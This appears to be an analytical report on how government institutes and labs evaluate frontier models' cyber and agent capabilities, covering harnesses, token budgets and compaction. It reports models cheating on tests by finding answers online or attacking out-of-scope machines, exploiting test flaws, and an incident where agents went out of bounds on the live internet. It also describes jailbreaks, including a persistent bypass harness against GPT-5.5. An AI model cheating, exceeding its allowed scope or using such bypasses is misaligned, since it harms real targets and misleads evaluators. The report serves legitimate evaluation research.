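The factor of 12.5 is larger than the differences in odds calculated from the scores in the table, which is largely to be expected when tasks vary in difficulty. On PortBench, the odds for scores of 78% and 44% differ by a factor of only about 4.5, and on most of the other benchmarks the difference is smaller. Suppose V4 Pro has a 5% chance at half the tasks in a set and an 80% chance at the other half, which averages 42.5%. With odds 12.5 times higher on every task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 40% and 98%, averaging 69%. The odds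 calculated from those averages differ only threefold, because GPT-5.5 has little room to outscore V4 Pro on the easy half.

A single score per model also hides uneven performance. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5.5 on one of the maths sets but 39 points behind on hacking, so the average of the two is of little use to a reader concerned about cyberattacks.

### Does a plain shared harness understate V4 Pro?

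The formula has no term for the harness. If the ReAct loop makes a task harder for every model by the same amount, the effect goes into δ, the task's difficulty, and the ranking doesn't change. If the loop suits one model worse than another, the effect goes into θ, the model's estimated ability, and the model looks less capable. CAISI's use of one harness for every model therefore solves the problem only to the extent that the harness hinders them all equally.

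There is good reason to doubt that it is. Developers train their models with particular tools and tool-call formats, as the trouble with o1 in 2024 showed, and OpenAI has asked testers to run its own Codex harness. Z.ai's page for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, describes testing it and two other Chinese models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, with time limits of two or six hours instead of a token budget. Some of the gap between developers' agent scores and CAISI's therefore comes from differences in setup.

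CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". This applies to all the models it tested, including GPT-5.5, so it does not show that these differences lowered V4 Pro's score more than the others'.

As a rough illustration, a better harness that doubled V4 Pro's odds of success on a task would be worth 200 × log₃ 2, or about 126 points on the ability scale for that task, and would raise a 32% chance to about 48%. Since CAISI placed V4 Pro near GPT-5 from August 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the US frontier moved about 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month. At that rate, 126 points is a little over two months of progress.

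That overstates the effect on the overall score, because a harness helps only with agent work, which covers two of CAISI's five domains, cyber and software engineering. If the five domains count about equally in the final estimate, V4 Pro would gain perhaps 50 points, which is equivalent to less than a month. This assumes that the US models gain nothing from better harnesses of their own.

V4 Pro would need about 345 more points to narrow the gap from eight months to DeepSeek's estimate of two. Its odds of success would have to be six or seven times higher on every task, including multiple-choice questions that involve no harness. A somewhat awkward ReAct loop is very unlikely to have lowered its odds that much. An outright fault in the harness could have done so on the agent tasks, since GLM-5.3's odds varied by a factor of more than 25 across the three settings in Japan, but CAISI's non-agent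 results would still be evidence against DeepSeek's estimate.

The "eight months" estimate is more reliable than any of the agent scores behind it. On PortBench, V4 Pro's 44% and GPT-5.5's 78% are both lower bounds on the models' ability to port software, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 34 points.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap separately, on cyber tasks alone. It put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's four-to-seven-month lag is somewhat smaller than the one CAISI found across five domains.

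### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 in the same way, running the weights on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and the ReAct agent. The main addition was ExploitBench, which CAISI rebuilt in Inspect. It tuned its agent to match the public version closely and set a limit of 300 messages per task, so its ExploitBench score is easier to compare with other people's than its SWE-Bench score is. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6.

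According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also ran the US models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, disabled so that blocked requests would not count as failures. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate before it can compare that model with these versions of theirs, which the public cannot get. All the models kept their refusal training, which could still have lowered some scores.

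Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a harder case because the testers worked before the weights were public. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They probably reached the model through servers that someone else ran. They don't report reproducing any of Moonshot's scores.

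The institutes gave Kimi K3's ability score a wider error margin because, with the other tests missing, it came from ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

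Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to NIST, and CAISI published its assessment of the model's cyber abilities on September 17. By the end of October, three government bodies and the developer had run ExploitBench on Z.ai's models, which allows an unusual comparison of their results. The figures come from the CAISI and joint assessments, 日本時事新聞 and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Scores out of 16 are given as percentages.

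| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment | 21.4% | |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 assessment | 24% | |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3 assessment | | about 61% |
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Apart from Japan's first run, the testers' and the developer's results agree quite well. CAISI's 61% is the highest figure for GLM-5.3, but CAISI took the best of three tries at each task and the Japanese institute made only one, so CAISI's method would give a higher score even with an identical harness. In the other runs, government testers using a plain agent scored slightly lower with Z.ai's models than Z.ai did, by less than four points once the Japanese institute had corrected its settings. This small gap is some evidence against the objection to CAISI's DeepSeek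 scores, but it is indirect because CAISI had fitted its ExploitBench agent to the public version and did not do so for PortBench.

Public weights also change what a safeguard test can show. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved writing working attack code without any stated bad intent. CAISI treated these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

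Anthropic's researchers judged the successor, GLM-5.3, more harshly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with its own products deserves some caution. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks on it, whereas outsiders cannot reproduce the results UK AISI obtained with OpenAI's private help.

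## UK AISI's 2026 cyber tests with its own simple agent

CAISI could only estimate how much its plain ReAct loop had lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores. UK AISI has measured something similar for leading US models by giving its own plain agent up to 40 times its usual token budget and recording how much the scores rose. Testers can run an agent for longer without knowing how the developer trained the model, though it takes more money and time. So if a large enough budget brings out most of what a model can do, testers need much less help from the developer with harnesses and prompts, at least for hacking.

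### The checklist and the fixed test

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, set out how the institute wanted its own teams to draw out a model's abilities. It cited research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The checklist asks researchers for:

- a baseline, so that they can judge any improvement against it
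- a chosen type of analysis and a small pilot before the full experiment
- safeguards against test tasks leaking into the tuning
- a search for egregious failures, with repairs, and a check that the model uses its tools properly
- prompt techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, until they have exhausted those that might help
- a record of what failed as well as what worked, so that other teams don't repeat it

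A tester can do all of this without the developer. Documentation would mostly speed up the repairs, as it would have with o1's tool calls. NAAIMES (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also includes elicitation experiments.

UK AISI deliberately elicits less capability from models than it could when tracking progress over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. The institute has a suite of "narrow" capture-the-flag tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets the same simple agent and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute uses the results to estimate an 80% time horizon, much as METR does for software tasks.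 The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

The institute acknowledges that both the cap and the simple agent understate what models can do. It accepts this because an unchanged setup lets it compare models released a year apart, and because the suite is too easy for the newest models without a cap. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which was 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved all six every time under the cap.

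Keeping the setup fixed makes the comparison fair only if the token cap holds back old and new models equally. CAISI made the same assumption about its harness. UK AISI's later figures contradict the assumption about the cap. In *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The gap between newer and older models widened as the budget grew. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If the institute's February trend, in which horizons double every 4.7 months, were steeper by the same amount, horizons would double about every 3 months.

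The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than the longest task in the suite as of May and presumably comes from extending the fitted curve past the data. The evidence supports the direction of the bias much better than its size.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated network

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine many skills, UK AISI built "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network that Kimi K3 later attacked. The Decoder reports that it has four subnets and around 20 machines. The agent starts with no passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

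UK AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the 32-step attack, while the institute gives 20 hours elsewhere. The best run in the paper completed 22 steps, which the paper equated to about 6 hours of expert work. The remaining 10 steps would therefore take an expert about 8 hours, so an average step count makes a model look closer to finishing than it is.

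Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, also reports that the model failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office computing section, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial controls.

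In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable, because two equally capable checkpoints would differ by that much more than a third of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

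GPT-5.5 has two published scores on The Last Ones. The Decoder's report of UK AISI's original findings gives 2 completions in 10, while the institute's May post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The institute may have run more attempts, regraded one, or tested a slightly different version. It did attribute the Mythos Preview results to a newer checkpoint in the same post, so it would probably have mentioned a new version of GPT-5.5 too.

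The discrepancy matters little for judging the model. A model that completes the attack a quarter of the time would succeed in exactly 2 of 10 attempts about 28% of the time, and in exactly 3 about 25%. Either result shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack.

The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some important ways, since nobody defends it and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The April post concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained entry, but makes no claim about well-defended ones.

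### What a larger budget buys

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular, a security company that also tests models for developers. UK AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens on a subset of its narrow tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but the total cost rises quickly with many tasks and several attempts at each.

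The gains were larger on the simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and according to the paper, this required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. The figure probably describes Opus 4.6, which averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and 16 in the April results. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million, a generous limit by the field's usual standards, would have reported that even Mythos Preview could not complete the attack.

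This is good evidence that a tester can recover a lot of capability just by spending more money, though the harness also contributed. In the earlier example of an agent whose record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, the record reaches 200,000 tokens at turn 100, after the attempt has used about 10 million tokens in total. Several of the models could take in at most 200,000 tokens at once, so without compaction the attempt would have to stop there, even with a budget of 100 million tokens.

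UK AISI used compaction to get past this limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model condenses the record once it passes 130,000 tokens. If the summary takes 10,000 tokens, the agent gets about 60 more turns before the next compaction and uses some 4 million tokens on them. On those assumptions, 100 million tokens would allow about 1,400 turns.

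The institute could not say how much of the improvement came from the harness design and how much from the models. But it found that newer models made better use of a large token budget than older ones in the same type of harness, so the model clearly matters. The compaction method is also the default in Inspect, which anyone can download. The evidence therefore supports a claim slightly narrower than "budget replaces know-how", namely that a tester with a competent generic harness can get much further with a large token budget than with a small one, without needing the developer's secrets.

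Adding tokens soon becomes expensive, however. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps with ten times as many tokens. If every further tenfold increase added about six more, it would need several hundred times its 100-million-token budget to finish all 32 steps, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars per attempt at the institute's rates. A government might pay that much, but an ordinary criminal probably would not, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. A better harness might finish all the steps for much less, but the budget experiments cannot show whether one exists.

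### Where more tokens do not help

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is one exception. In April, UK AISI found that the first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected more gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's progress on The Last Ones had levelled off below full completion. Their curves rest on only five attempts, so this is weak evidence. But if the result is right, the remaining failures were not caused by a lack of tokens. The cause could be a limit of the model or of the harness, and a larger token budget wouldn't show which. Giving the model expert hints during an attempt, as the institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, would be a better test.

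The benefit of a larger budget also depends heavily on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same kind of simple agent, and compared the usual published budget with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
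| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on software tasks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. An agent on a hacking task gets this feedback constantly, while one answering an open-ended question about growing a virus gets almost none. Testers therefore probably can't make up for weak elicitation in biology by using more tokens, and developers' advice is likely to be more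 useful there.

In the cyber tests, the institute's software also told the agent when it had succeeded, which may have helped a little. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they did not. The effect is probably smaller in hacking, where an agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded, for example by looking at what is in a database it has reached. McFadyen and colleagues did not measure the effect in the cyber tests, because all the runs included that feedback.

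Time is another limit. A run of 1,400 turns at 20 seconds each takes almost eight hours. A tester can run attempts in parallel, but the developer limits how many requests it can send per minute, and a pre-release test may last only a week. Large budgets therefore make a tester less dependent on the developer's advice but more dependent on its servers.

UK AISI now tests models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which involve checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. This would help with models that run out of tokens, but it would not catch a model that uses its whole budget refusing to begin.

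### Reading the transcripts

One of the models the institute tested did this. In a 2025 case study of transcript analysis, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of a ReAct agent running on nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, and nothing in those pass rates suggested a problem.

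The staff read a sample of failed attempts, then used a program to count messages and tool calls, and finally had another language model search for signs of refusal or giving up. They found several problems.

| Sign of trouble | What the transcripts showed | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One model refused in about 30% of its attempts, usually by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting flags | A version of the model that refuses less |
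| Few tool calls | Three models made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages | Different prompts |
| Little reasoning | Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the staff had set it to "high" | An explanation of the setting from the developer |
| Giving up | Some models wrote long farewells or asked the user for help | Different prompts, or nothing if the model is out of ideas |

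The refusing model had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Multiplying its budget by 20 would have produced more refusals and no more information. Testers can change the prompts themselves, but they need the developer to provide a less restricted version of the model and to explain reliably why a reasoning setting had so little effect.

The harness in the case study also left out the model's reasoning when it sent back earlier messages at each turn, a weakness that the institute described but did not call a fault. Japan's testers later had to correct this setting, among others, for GLM-5.3. The effect on the nine models may have been far smaller than on GLM-5.3, since models differ in how much they rely on their earlier reasoning, but the case study did not test it.

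Reading transcripts shows that a score may be too low, but not by how much. UK AISI couldn't say how many more tasks the models would have solved after repairs, because it would have had to change the setup and run the tests again. Searching 90 failed attempts for one kind of statement cost only about £30. UK AISI has since released two open-source tools for this kind of work, Inspect Scout and Transect, according to its blog.

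### Internet access and what a score means

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. In late 2025, CAISI had a language model search its old test logs for cheating, and staff checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges that the institutes used to test o1, GPT-5 had solved challenges three times by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and o3 had done so once. If GPT-5's three cases were different challenges that it never solved without cheating, they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score on the 40 tasks. CAISI also found that o3 had downloaded newer versions of software it was supposed to fix, which already contained the repairs made by human programmers.

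Whether a test should allow internet access depends on the claim it is meant to support. Real attackers have the internet, so cutting it off makes a test less realistic and may leave the model without a tool it would normally download. But with open access, a model can look up published solutions to public tasks, so its score reflects both its hacking ability and its ability to find answers that wouldn't exist for a new real target.

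UK AISI's private tasks reduce this problem because nobody has published answers to them, but models still try to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which UK AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the web for solutions and attacking machines that were not part of the task. The institute says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. That is reassuring about the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scores, although the institute acknowledges that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

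Later that month, open internet access proved to carry risks well beyond wrong scores. The incident in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations took place in a test of seven models on two simulated networks, one existing and one new. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, in ten of which an agent went out of bounds on the live internet. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Those runs could not fairly measure skill whatever the agent did, and a failure would have counted against the model for the tester's error.

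UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls. Internet access used to be the default for these simulated networks, but staff must now justify it for each test. The institute also planned finer controls that would keep some realism. By October 1, it had added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

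Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable. If a new model does worse than Mythos Preview did in April, it may be less capable, or it may have lacked a tool that Mythos Preview could download. The simplest way to tell would be to rerun an older model under the new controls. A drop in its score would show roughly how much the restrictions lower performance, though the effect may differ for newer models that use the web more.

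In early December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into "Zero Energy", a hardened company network. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as the most difficult range the institute had built. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the designers planted no route for an attacker, so there was no prepared solution to leak. These latest results are therefore harder to attribute to looking up answers, and they are strong evidence of skill. A failure would have meant much less than one on The Last Ones, since nobody could be sure beforehand that a way in existed.

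### What Anthropic and OpenAI supplied

In its April and May accounts of the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tests, UK AISI does not mention a harness, prompt or elicitation advice from either company. The agent, tasks and budgets appear to have been its own. The companies may still have given advice privately, but the published design left little room to use it, because tailoring the setup to one model would have spoiled the comparison with the others.

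Developers influenced the tests through the models they supplied. Anthropic provided both checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the institute raised its estimate of the frontier after receiving the newer one. If Anthropic had sent only the older one, the public record would still show that the model had not solved Cooling Tower, even though the testers had made no mistake. The institute also needs developers' permission to run their models without the filters that block hacking requests, as it did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

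ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic will also require outside testers to commit to practices including hardened sandboxes with no internet access. The requirement is reasonable, given what its models did in the summer's incidents. If it also applies to government testers, Anthropic will have decided one of the main settings of their cyber tests, and these restrictions probably lower the score.

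UK AISI's access to reasoning also differed between models. It could examine the raw reasoning of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol in its cheating study, but it did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 did not finish The Last Ones, staff could presumably read every command the model sent and every reply it got, but they may not have been able to see whether it had misunderstood the network or had found the right plan and lost it when the harness condensed the record.

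## OpenAI's request that testers run its Codex harness

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its own simple agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published on May 29, asks anyone measuring the capabilities of an OpenAI model to run at least a baseline in Codex, the harness through which many of the company's customers use its models for programming. OpenAI called this a "common floor". It also said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models, but it did not include that guidance in the post.

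If testers agree, OpenAI will have written part of the setup for every capability test of its own models. Whether that is a problem depends on how much the harness changes the result and on what the test is for.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI argues that no single harness suits every test, because testers use their results to support different claims.

| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends | What the tester should report |
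|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do tasks of this kind | The strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have, including tools and budget | The harness, the guidance, the budget, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use |
| Comparison: one model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup, its cost and its known limits |
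| Safeguards: the protections hold against a certain kind of attacker | Whatever setup produces the strongest credible attack by that attacker | The safeguard settings, the attack method, the harness and the effort allowed |

A plain agent that never changes is therefore a reasonable choice for tracking models over time. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example. When METR moved its tests to new software and a larger set of tasks, it announced the change and remeasured models, so that the effect of a new harness would not be mistaken for progress in the models. But a plain agent is a poor choice for finding out whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation in such tests a "measurement failure", and says that if a score is still rising with the budget, the tester should present it only as a lower bound.

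According to the post, UK AISI's red team used Codex to write a custom harness for the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. The harness inserted a reusable bypass pattern into the conversation, kept it there from turn to turn, and applied it to all the malicious queries. Someone with less skill could presumably run the same tool. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard test without such a tool supports only a narrow claim about resistance to simple prompting. It also warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

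A strong harness can also inflate a score, for instance by making it easier to cheat. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI therefore wants testers to check every set of results for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

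### Compaction and long cyber tasks

OpenAI's main evidence that the harness matters is that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's simulated networks when the harness uses compaction. Compaction usually works like this, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the record with a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of what the model can take in at once.
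2. When the record reaches the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarize its work so far.
3. The harness discards the record and starts a new one, which holds the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on from the summary, and it may not know that anything is missing.

OpenAI does not state in the text of its post how much GPT-5.5 gained from compaction or how many runs the claim is based on. The networks are probably the ones in GPT-5.5's system card, which lists 15 scenarios. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. OpenAI attributed the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence, which fits the claim about compaction, since a persistent model gains more from extra turns.

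This pass mark of at least one success in 16 trials would hide most harness effects. Suppose that compaction raises a model's chance of success on one scenario from 10% to 30% per trial. Its chance of passing rises from 81% to more than 99%, so it would usually pass either way. Success rates per trial show the difference much better, and a tester checking OpenAI's claim should use those.

The claim is plausible even though OpenAI ran the test on its own networks. Some of UK AISI's long runs on its 32-step attack also needed compaction, which the institute got from public software, without Codex. OpenAI's evidence is therefore a good argument against using harnesses with no compaction, but a weaker argument for using Codex in particular.

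Salle and colleagues tested whether the details of compaction matter by varying when and how one open-source harness, OpenCode, condensed the record. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in a million tokens, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which takes in 400,000, was more sensitive. On PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of a research paper, it scored about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 at 160,000. The tests covered only three papers with two runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

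No method did better than the ordinary summary in step 2, including one that saved the full record to a file for the agent to consult. Some methods did worse, but only for some models. When the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's did not fall. A developer could prevent that mistake with one sentence of guidance, and the tester could check the advice in an afternoon by running a few tasks with and without the earlier reasoning.

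Compaction does little harm to a coding agent's work because its progress is saved in files it can reread. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) contrasts this with search tasks, where most of the evidence exists only in the record. An attack on a network probably falls between the two. The agent's scripts stay on disk, but a password it saw at turn 40 is lost unless the agent saved it or the summary includes it.

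Compaction also easily loses rules. Salle and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent had to rebuild a program and was told not to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the existing version. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth, about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This matters for cyber tests, where the agent has to remember which machines it may attack. Testers could easily fix this by having their own harness or Codex repeat the rules after each summary.

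### METR's comparison

Three months before OpenAI published its request, METR tested whether developers' harnesses beat its own and found no sign that they did. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness it first developed for o1-preview. Before each action in Triframe, one agent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. In February 2026, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same suite of tasks. It gave Opus 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, the same budgets as in its own harnesses.

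METR changed the developers' harnesses very little, adding messages that told the agent how many tokens remained and making the harnesses retry model requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harness, and checked the transcripts from those tasks for technical faults. Some correct answers had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. It looked only for faults that hurt the developers' harnesses, so any bias from this step favored the developers.

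METR used a bootstrap to see how much the result depended on the particular tasks and runs in the test. A bootstrap draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. METR calculated the time horizon for both harnesses from that set, noted which was longer, and repeated this many times. The bootstrap share is the percentage of draws in which a given harness had the longer time horizon.

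| Model | Developer's harness | METR's harness | Share of draws won by the developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

A share of 50% means the data favor neither harness. Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant only if the share is above 97.5% or below 2.5%. The 14.5% for Codex is therefore weak evidence that Triframe was better. If the differences between draws follow a bell curve, Codex was behind by about one standard error.

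A bootstrap share does not measure the size of a gap. Nor does a share of 50.7% prove that Claude Code and ReAct are equally good, because a noisy test can miss a real difference. METR's time horizons have wide margins of error. Comparing two harnesses on the same tasks removes some of that noise, but the comparison could probably still have missed a 20% gain, though it would have been much less likely to miss a doubling of the time horizon.

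METR tested the objection that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran the test again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not repeat this for GPT-5 in Codex.

It also listed limitations it did not test. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for coding, might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5 does, although METR doubted that the gain would be more than twofold. METR's adaptations of the two harnesses were still rough, and extra prompting to keep the model from giving up early might have helped moderately.

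The transcripts suggest why a polished product might not help in a test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Developers build these harnesses mostly for people who check in on the work, but METR's agents work alone.

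In earlier trials, METR had also seen no major improvement from running Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still includes Claude Code and Codex among the candidates when it chooses a harness for each new model on a small development set. It then runs each task in a larger set six times. OpenAI's request would add a Codex run even when another harness had done better on the development set.

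### Other controlled studies

Other researchers have found both much larger gaps and gaps close to zero. The largest well-known gap comes from 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues, cited in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. That model dates from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77.6% with the open harness OpenHands, compared with Anthropic's own published figure of 80.9%. The survey puts the usual advantage of developers' published scores at 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models.

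Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a harness that split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 points. But the ReAct loop used a different web tool from the other two harnesses, and Starace switched off reasoning for every model, so Claude's 28-point gap is not purely the effect of the loop. The 28-point gap also excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points.

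Newer models still score differently in different harnesses. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Of the five harnesses that ran Astra, Codex ranked fourth, third and second on the three benchmarks, at most 5 points behind the best. Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5 on two of the three.

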